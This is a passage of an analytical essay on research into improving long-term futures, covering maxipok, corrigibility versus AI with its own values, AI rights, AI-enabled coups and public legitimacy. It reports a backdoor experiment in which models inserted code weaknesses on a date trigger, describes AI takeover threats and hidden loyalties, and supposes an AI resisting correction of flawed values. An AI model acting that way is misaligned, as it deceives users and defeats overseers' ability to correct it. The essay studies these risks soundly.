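Those numbers of people are invented, and MacAskill and Trammell estimate a ratio instead. They guess that work on quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, a "rough guesstimate" based on money and labour, adjusted for the quality of the labour. They also guess that quality is 10 to 100 times harder to improve, which they consider the least certain part of the argument. The two factors roughly cancel. Taken literally, and assuming their figure for the size of the problem is right, these estimates make work on quality about 100 times as valuable at the margin, with a range of 10 to 1,000 times. They conclude only that work on quality is at least roughly comparable in value to work on survival.

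That caution seems right, especially since these guesses come from people who want more of this work. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, takes a similar position but also works for Forethought. An independent count would help, though deciding whom to include would be hard. Many people campaign against dictatorship, for example, but very few study how to prevent a military coup carried out with AI.

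MacAskill and Trammell expect work on good long-term futures to remain neglected. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to cut their risk of all dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. As the dangers become more obvious, some of that money should go to prevention, but there is no similar hidden demand for a fair division of galaxies.

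This is a reason to expect the work to be difficult as well as neglected. It's easier to get people to act on a danger they already fear than to make them care about something new, and companies that own digital minds may oppose rights for them. A single country can stockpile masks or pay for research on controlling AI, but rules for space usually need a treaty. MacAskill and Trammell's best reason for optimism is that research on AI takeover looked just as hopeless early on. They doubted it themselves, but dozens of organisations now work on it. That is encouraging, though people are more likely to remember the fields that took off than the ones that didn't.

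### The older rule

Bostrom holds that reducing existential risk should come first. He simplified this view into a rule called *maxipok*, short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that Maxipok works only if nearly all likely futures are either almost worthless or extremely good, and nothing people do can produce one in between. They call this assumption *dichotomy*. To show what can go wrong without it, they imagine that terrorists could soon use a bioweapon to kill everyone. A world government would eliminate this 1% risk of extinction, but its authoritarian control and the loss of diversity would make the future 5% worse forever. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though the future's expected value would be 95% of its full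 value with it and 99% without it.

The example depends on the risk being small. If the chance of extinction without a world government were above 5%, the world government would be better. Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six. The example shows that maxipok can give the wrong answer, but not how often it does.

Dichotomy might be true if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, since a civilisation would then either find that use or achieve almost nothing by comparison. Dostoevsky wrote that one might give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epileptic seizures. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about how much better the best use is. They add that even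 if it is vastly better, different groups might control different parts of space. If a third of the galaxies went to people who put them to the best use, the future would be worth about a third of the maximum, and slightly increasing that share would improve it without preventing any catastrophe.

A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, replied that dividing space among many groups could have the opposite effect. Suppose 10,000 independent groups each have a 50% chance of using their territory well. Together they will almost certainly use between 49% and 51% of it well, so all futures in which we survive will be worth about the same, and surviving until the division matters most. This is true if the odds are fixed, but if better education or institutions raised every group's chance from 50% to 60%, the future would be worth about a fifth more.

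Another reader objected that maxipok was never meant to be right in every case. Bostrom called it "at best" a rule of thumb, so critics need to show that some other rule gives better advice in practice. The same reader suspected that most lasting mistakes would leave the future with less than a tenth of its possible value, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. Maxipok also has a political advantage, because the United States, China and Russia could all agree not to destroy the world much more easily than they could agree on which values or procedures should last.

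Its supporters also argue that survival keeps every other option open, because a civilisation that survives can still correct its mistakes. In the *Discussion Thread* for a 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant didn't want to shape the future beyond making sure it exists. Visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad now, while most moral views at least agree that extinction should be avoided.

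This is a good argument against imposing a detailed utopia. But survival keeps options open only if people are free to use them. People under a permanent dictatorship, for example, would survive but couldn't choose a better future. So anyone who wants to preserve options has a reason to protect people's ability to change course as well as their lives.

### Should AI have values of its own?

The two aims conflict directly when a company decides what to train an AI system to do. It can train the system to accept correction, so that people can change its goals or switch it off, or it can give the system good values and let it act on them. Accepting correction is safer if the training goes slightly wrong, because people can then repair the mistake. But a system that always obeys will also obey a general who orders it to arrest the parliament. A system with good values might refuse that order,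 but it might also resist correction if those values were flawed, because it would see the correction as a change for the worse.

MacAskill and Trammell want AI to have good values partly as insurance, so that an AI that did overthrow humanity would still create a good future. In the earlier example, *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%. If the remaining 20% is all AI takeover, and good values raised the worth of the future after a takeover from 0 to 0.05, the expected value would rise by 0.01, as much as halving the risk of takeover would raise it. But if an AI with values of its own were twice as likely to take over, the whole gain would disappear. The calculation also leaves out what a takeover would be like for the people alive at the time.

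A compromise would be to train AI to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, but to refuse a short list of orders, such as orders to help someone seize power. Forethought seems to want something similar, asking for AI that is "not merely corrigible but also loaded with good, reflective values". Someone would still need the authority to fix errors in the list, and a would-be dictator would want that authority.

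### One guarded project or several?

A single project to build superintelligence would have fewer sites to protect from spies, and could stop for safety tests without being overtaken. But it would make it easier for a small group to seize power, a danger Stefan Torges described in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026. MacAskill and Assadi recommend spreading power within whatever institutions govern AGI, so that no country or company dominates.

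Suppose a future under a permanent dictator is worth 0.02 and other surviving futures are worth 0.12.

| | One guarded project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 90% | 80% |
| Chance that someone then seizes permanent power | 15% | 3% |
| Expected value | 0.0945 | 0.0936 |

The single project is very slightly better, but if its chance of producing a dictator were 20%, its expected value would fall to 0.090 and several projects would be better. Nobody can estimate these chances to within five percentage points. Looking for designs that avoid the choice would be more useful. For example, several countries could share one well-guarded site and have to approve every major decision. This would make a coup harder, though the countries might disagree when they had to act quickly.

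### Work that does both

Much of the time, the same work helps with survival and quality. Suppose a law requires two independent groups to approve any change to a military AI system. This makes it harder for a rogue AI to gain control of the army, and also harder for an ambitious general. MacAskill and Assadi give a formula for separating the two effects. If an action changes survival from *S*₀ to *S*₁ and quality from *F*₀ to *F*₁, its total benefit is

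(*S*₁ − *S*₀) × *F*₀ + *S*₁ × (*F*₁ − *F*₀).

If the law raises survival from 80% to 82% and quality from 10% to 11%, the gain from survival is 0.002 and the gain from quality is 0.0082. Someone who counted only the effect on survival would miss about four-fifths of the benefit, but would still support the law.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, jackva objected that few interventions clearly serve one aim rather than the other, so settling which matters more would help little. This is a fair criticism of ranking the two aims in general, but it applies less to specific decisions, such as whether an AI should ever refuse an order.

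### A vote on the priority

The post responded to a vote. *Existential Choices Debate Week* records that from 17 to 23 March 2025, Forum users debated whether extra work would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. A footnote defined "we" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include an AI that had killed every human.

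This made the votes hard to interpret. In the *Discussion Thread*, one person who thought AI takeover deserved the most attention voted against prioritising preventing extinction, because he expected the AI to live on. Another ignored the footnote and voted fairly strongly in favour. A total would therefore combine answers to different questions, and the voters already had an unusual interest in the subject.

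One voter, whose comment showed 29% agreement, sided with preventing extinction mainly because they doubted that anyone could improve the futures in which we survive. Several others shared this doubt. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, suggested asking whether any way of improving the future has as much moral support as preventing extinction. Preventing permanent dictatorship may come closest, since people with very different ideals would all lose under one.

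Other voters thought survival itself might do harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a surviving civilisation is worth 0.1 and a 10% chance that it is worth −1, because it fills space with suffering. The average is −0.01, so preventing extinction would make things slightly worse. In the April 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader argued that people may change so much that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. If so, preventing extinction would add nothing in the long run, and the only way to help would be to improve the future we get if we survive. In MacAskill and Trammell's model, there is reason to raise the chance of survival only if the average is positive, which they assume.

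### What about people who need help now?

Both kinds of work can look like a distraction from helping people who are ill or hungry today. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that malaria programmes can save a life for roughly $5,000. Employing fifty researchers at $200,000 each costs $10 million a year, enough to save about 2,000 people at that price.

Work on survival can be defended against this objection without counting future generations. Reducing the risk of human extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would save, on average, 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive. Saving that many through malaria programmes would cost about $400 million, so a project that achieved the reduction for less would be better even if only living people counted. Preventing a dictatorship would also help people alive today, but deciding how to divide galaxies would not. The objection is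 therefore strongest against the research that would help them least.

For those parts, the case relies on *longtermism*, roughly the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* examines how far-reaching the most plausible version of this view is, without reaching a firm conclusion. In his introduction to the series for Forethought, MacAskill accepts that people can also have special obligations to those alive now, and says that these generally favour work on survival. Someone who takes those obligations seriously can still fund a few researchers, since the money needn't come from malaria programmes. But if a donor is choosing between malaria programmes and this research, 2,000 lives a year is a lot to give up for work that may not influence anyone.

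## What would the research consist of, and can it change what happens?

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill divides the research agenda into theory and application. A theorist might ask whether people will start to act on ideology once they have satisfied all their selfish wishes. An applied researcher might take one development, such as extremely accurate lie detection, estimate how much it matters, work out how to govern it, and list actions people could take. MacAskill thinks the applied work is more valuable at present. He also warns that many of his suggestions may be misguided or even harmful.

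### Rights for AI systems

MacAskill divides the rights that digital minds might have into welfare rights, such as a right not to suffer, economic rights to own property and earn money, and political rights, such as the vote. Most of the discussion so far concerns consciousness and welfare. He wants early work on economic and political rights because they affect who holds power as well as how digital minds are treated.

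Researchers mostly approach the question through game theory and comparisons with existing law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider an AI whose goals conflict with ours. If it can't own anything and people may delete it at any time, it loses little by resisting them. People who realise this have a reason to act first, and so does the AI. Rights to own property, make contracts and sue could make peaceful trade more attractive to both sides than a fight.

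This works best if the AI would settle for a modest share of resources. Forethought's *Our research* catalogue includes a proposal by Elliott Thornley and MacAskill to train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of seizing everything and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources linearly, only a guaranteed share above 10% would keep it peaceful. If the value it places on resources grows with their square root, any share above 1% would be enough. Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic that developers could train AI to be risk-averse in this way.

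So there is now an argument for giving AI systems some economic rights whether or not they are conscious. But an AI with money could rent computers and hire people to help it take over, and MacAskill accepts that granting too many rights too early could make a loss of control more likely. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, in 2022 and 2024 respectively.

### Who governs the builders of superintelligence?

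MacAskill fears that the organisation that builds superintelligence could become something like a world government, even if nobody intends it. Its board would decide whose orders the AI obeys, and would probably have the final say wherever the written rules were unclear. If AI then did more than 99% of all work, the board would control most of what happened in the world, and would itself decide whether to give power back.

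One way to study the problem is to imagine someone who wants to seize power, list what they would need, and look for ways to deny it to them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar did this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) and identified three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. The remedies include auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, sharing the most advanced systems with several parties, and buying military AI from more than one supplier.

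Experiments suggest that the second danger is real. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described models they had trained to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic asked four teams to find a hidden objective in a model, and three succeeded. The fourth could use the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data. This result is useful to anyone drafting a law on audits, because an inspector who is only allowed to chat with the army's AI could easily miss a secret loyalty.

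Stefan Torges points out that governments will use AI in areas such as intelligence and policing, where companies can't supervise it and parliaments can hardly see it. His proposals include oversight by other branches of government and separate behavioural rules for AI systems that governments use. Researchers also work through hard cases, such as an AI that runs army supplies and receives an apparently lawful order to cut off food to a city during a disputed election. The AI may be helping to overthrow an elected government if it obeys, or overruling one if it refuses.

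### Better ways to decide together

Many of these choices will go to a vote, and the result can depend on the voting method. Suppose 100 delegates must choose between letting companies own digital minds, giving digital minds voting rights, and adopting temporary protections. Forty delegates prefer ownership, 35 prefer voting rights, and 25 prefer protections. Protections are the second choice of the other 75.

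If each delegate names one option, ownership wins with 40 votes. Instant-runoff voting removes the option with the fewest first choices, so protections are eliminated first. If 15 of their 25 supporters rank ownership second, ownership wins again, 55 to 45. But protections would beat ownership 60 to 40 head to head, and would beat the vote option 65 to 35. The Schulze method, which compares the options in pairs, would therefore choose protections. Approval voting would too if delegates approved their first two choices.

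MacAskill also wants to know whether a voting method encourages people to vote for what they think is right, what benefits them, or what will look good to others. Mathematics alone can't settle this, so researchers need trials. MacAskill suggests that AI could realistically simulate new institutions before anyone sets them up. Real trials can end abruptly, as when North Dakota in 2025 banned the approval voting that Fargo had adopted for city elections in 2018.

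Some evidence suggests that AI can help people find common ground. In a 2024 study, Google DeepMind researchers trained an AI mediator to read people's opinions on divisive political questions and draft a statement that the group could support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. This is encouraging, but endorsing a statement is much easier than giving up money or territory.

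### Tools for reasoning and coordination

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes nineteen technologies that people might soon build with AI. Some would help individuals. A "guardian angel", for instance, would warn you when you are about to do something you may regret. Others would help groups. For example, two countries could let a trusted AI system inspect their secret facilities and report only whether each is keeping an agreement.

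Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes several tools, explaining what each would do, how it might work, what it might cost and where someone could start. One would extend the community notes on X, the social network, to the rest of the web. On X, users write short corrections to misleading posts, and a note appears only if readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought guesses that with AI writing the notes, checking a post would cost between one and ten cents, or at most a thousandth of a cent per reader if 10,000 people read the post.

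Another tool would highlight misleading rhetoric as you read. If it needs five AI calls per sentence, at 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) per call, an hour's reading uses about three million tokens. That would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds, so the tool makes more sense for a newspaper than for a private reader.

Bots already write notes on X that human raters approve, so at least one idea works in a basic form. Getting people to use and trust the tools may be harder. For example, if a service rated pundits on their past predictions, those with the worst records would have a reason to attack it or set up a rival that rates them more favorably.

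### Stories, maps and training programmes

Some researchers start by imagining a whole future world instead of a single policy. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran a worldbuilding contest. Teams had to describe a hopeful 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years and there had been no major war. They wrote a history of the years in between, stories about a day in someone's life, and answers to questions about how their world worked.

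Writing the history forces people to think about the transition, which most visions leave out. But the rules guaranteed a happy ending, so the entries couldn't show how likely one was. Vivid detail can also make a story seem more probable than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and US–Soviet relations would break down, and asked another group about the breakdown alone. The first group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because the breakdown alone includes every case in which both happen.

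*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* instead compares existing proposals by asking what would have to be true for each to work. It finds that some arguments about which future to want stem from disagreements about other questions, such as whether there are moral truths that a capable thinker could discover. People who believe such truths exist have more reason to let a single AI system work out what humanity should value. The survey can't settle whether they exist, but it can help people see when that is what they disagree about.

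*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) sets out a programme for changing how developers train AI now. It argues that most alignment research tries to prevent harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness and neglected what makes life go well. A chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb can still flatter its users or help someone run a factory farm more efficiently.

They want developers to change every stage of training. The data would include more examples of careful moral reasoning from different cultures, and training would give separate rewards for qualities such as honesty. The model's memory would keep track of a user's long-term goals. Developers would also follow users over time to see whether AI had made them more capable or more dependent. If a student gets help with algebra, for example, success would mean she could later solve similar problems by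 herself. Existing tests of how well AI supports flourishing mostly grade single answers.

Laukkonen and colleagues know that this could become paternalism, so they want users and communities to choose the goals. That is a good rule, but most people never change their default settings, so somebody still has to choose the defaults. The paper sets out a programme but doesn't test a model trained this way. It is mainly about people who use AI today, and its relevance to the far future is indirect. Leaders may one day rely on AI advisers, and it matters whether those advisers flatter them.

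### Did early work on AI risk change anything?

The closest precedent for this research is the work on AI risk before 2015, when few people took the subject seriously. Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began in 2000. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Elon Musk recommended it and soon gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute for safety research.

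There is good evidence that this work influenced individuals. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. In 2015, Altman praised Bostrom's book on his blog, and later that year he and Musk helped found OpenAI. In 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The early writers also introduced terms that researchers still use. Laukkonen and colleagues, for example, cite a 2015 MIRI paper on corrigibility when they explain what it means for humans to be able to override an AI.

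It is much harder to show that the early work made the world safer. Yudkowsky wanted people to solve the safety problem before they built AGI, but Altman credited him with speeding AGI up. The early warnings may have helped start the race they were meant to prevent. They probably also led companies to hire safety researchers earlier. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop a way to train AI on human preferences. Companies later used it to make chatbots more useful, which helped both safety and sales.

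Nobody can observe what would have happened without the early work. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and other people would surely have worried once AI could hold a conversation. The early work may have brought those worries forward by only a few years. That could still matter a lot if people founded the leading companies during those years.

Effects on policy are harder still to trace. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three *imaginaries*, or shared pictures of what technology will do to society, using one text each from MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present harms. They see similar assumptions in government policy, such as the 2023 US executive order, which applied special rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. However, they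 say it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route. Any influence also may not last, as President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

Nanotechnology is a warning about this kind of success. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that could build things atom by atom, and he co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for them. He helped make the subject famous, but other scientists decided what the term meant. When the US government launched a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, most of the money went to materials, chemistry and electronics.

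### Have recent visions changed anything?

The best recent example concerns AI welfare. In November 2024, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a report by a group of philosophers and AI researchers, urged companies to prepare for the possibility that some AI systems matter morally. Anthropic hired one of the report's authors, Kyle Fish, and cited the report when it announced a research programme on AI welfare in April 2025. That August, it let some of its models end abusive conversations. But Anthropic had also supported an early project on which the report was based, so the company was already interested.

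The link is weaker for AI-enabled coups. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model, Claude, which tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. One reason it gives is that takeovers have needed many people to cooperate, and AI could remove this check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had made the same argument nine months earlier. They may have influenced the constitution, but Anthropic could also have drawn on the very old idea that soldiers can stop a coup by refusing orders.

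The link between a report and a law is clearer in California. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, and that September he signed a law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The experts had influence because the governor had asked for their advice, and they wrote about safety rules, not about what a good future would look like.

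An author who runs a company can act even faster. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to pace the development of the most advanced AI and committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Britain's ARIA is also putting public money into AI agents that negotiate, much as Krier and Forethought propose, though the similarity doesn't prove that either of them influenced the funding.

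So written proposals sometimes change what organisations do, mostly when someone inside already wants the change. None of these cases shows that a picture of the long-term future changed a binding law.

### Who asked these people?

The people who write about good futures are a small, homogeneous group. *Mapping Positive Visions* draws, by its own account, almost entirely on AI safety, effective altruism, rationalist blogs and analytic philosophy, and it lists religious and non-Western thought as future work. Its acknowledgements name sixteen people for mentoring or feedback, at least eight of whom have written for Forethought.

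A small group can review each other's work carefully and still miss the same mistakes. If ten reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a mistake, at least one will notice it 97% of the time. If they all have the same blind spots, the chance stays at 30%. A reader commenting on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill's short version of his agenda, observed that its priorities, such as peace, democracy and good governance, are close to ordinary moral intuitions. The reader liked this common ground but also found it "perhaps suspicious".

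New fields usually start with a few people who know each other, and that doesn't make their arguments wrong. The objection about legitimacy is more serious, because it would apply even if their arguments were right. For example, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor propose in a Forethought paper that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to enforce a narrow universal code. They discuss the drawbacks, including lock-in and constant surveillance. But billions of people would have reason to object if such a rule took effect because a few researchers had persuaded the right official.

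Researchers can reply that a proposal isn't a decision, and that if they stop writing, a few companies and governments will decide anyway. This is a good defence of publishing ideas, but a weaker one of changing laws without public attention. MacAskill's proposed clause on claims beyond the solar system could affect who owns most of the universe, so it should get a public debate, even if that makes it harder to pass.

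The wider public may also want something different. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, 69% of American adults supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans, while only 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Pew reported in 2025 that 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of AI experts. People may change their minds as they learn more, and both surveys covered only Americans. Still, most research on good futures is about how to live well with superintelligence, which many people would rather not build.

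Researchers could do more to include them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. DAIR goes further and wants communities affected by technology to help choose the research questions and be paid for their work. Forethought could, for example, pay farmers in Kenya or Catholic nuns in Brazil to criticise its plans for space before it sends the plans to governments.

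### Visions that help their authors

Attractive visions can also be good advertising. A company that promises to cure cancer gives investors a reason to fund it and politicians a reason not to regulate it. Andreessen, who invests in technology for a living, says in his manifesto that technology can solve every material problem. Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that all three of the texts they study treat one path as inevitable unless people adopt the author's solution, which makes other policies look pointless. They studied only one text per group, but their warning also applies to much of the writing about an intelligence explosion.

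*Positive Alignment* has sixteen authors, including staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose employers would benefit if people saw chatbots as guides to a better life. A self-interested claim can still be true, so it helps to look for parts of a vision that go against its authors' interests. If the student in the algebra example really learns to manage alone, she may use the chatbot less. A company that published how well students manage alone, and rewarded its managers for improving that result, would give some evidence that it meant what it said.

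### What can research do in a race?

Even a fair and popular plan may fail if the people building AI are afraid of losing. MacAskill expects both American and Chinese leaders to want to slow an intelligence explosion, because an economy that doubled every six months could threaten their power. But each side also has a reason to speed up secretly.

Research can sometimes show that competitors in a race have more room to slow down than they think. In a paper in Forethought's catalogue, Avi Parrack argues that the United States can probably slow down without losing its lead, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If it used only a third of that to advance its models, it would still be using three times China's total. Parrack warns that the plan could go wrong if export controls on chips failed at the same time. The argument also offers little reassurance to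 two American companies that are racing each other.

Ideas can reach those companies through the people the companies depend on. MacAskill notes that AI researchers influence the race by choosing where to work, and investors by choosing what to fund. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google didn't renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Employees will lose most of this influence once AI can do their research, so anyone who hopes to persuade them has to do it before then.
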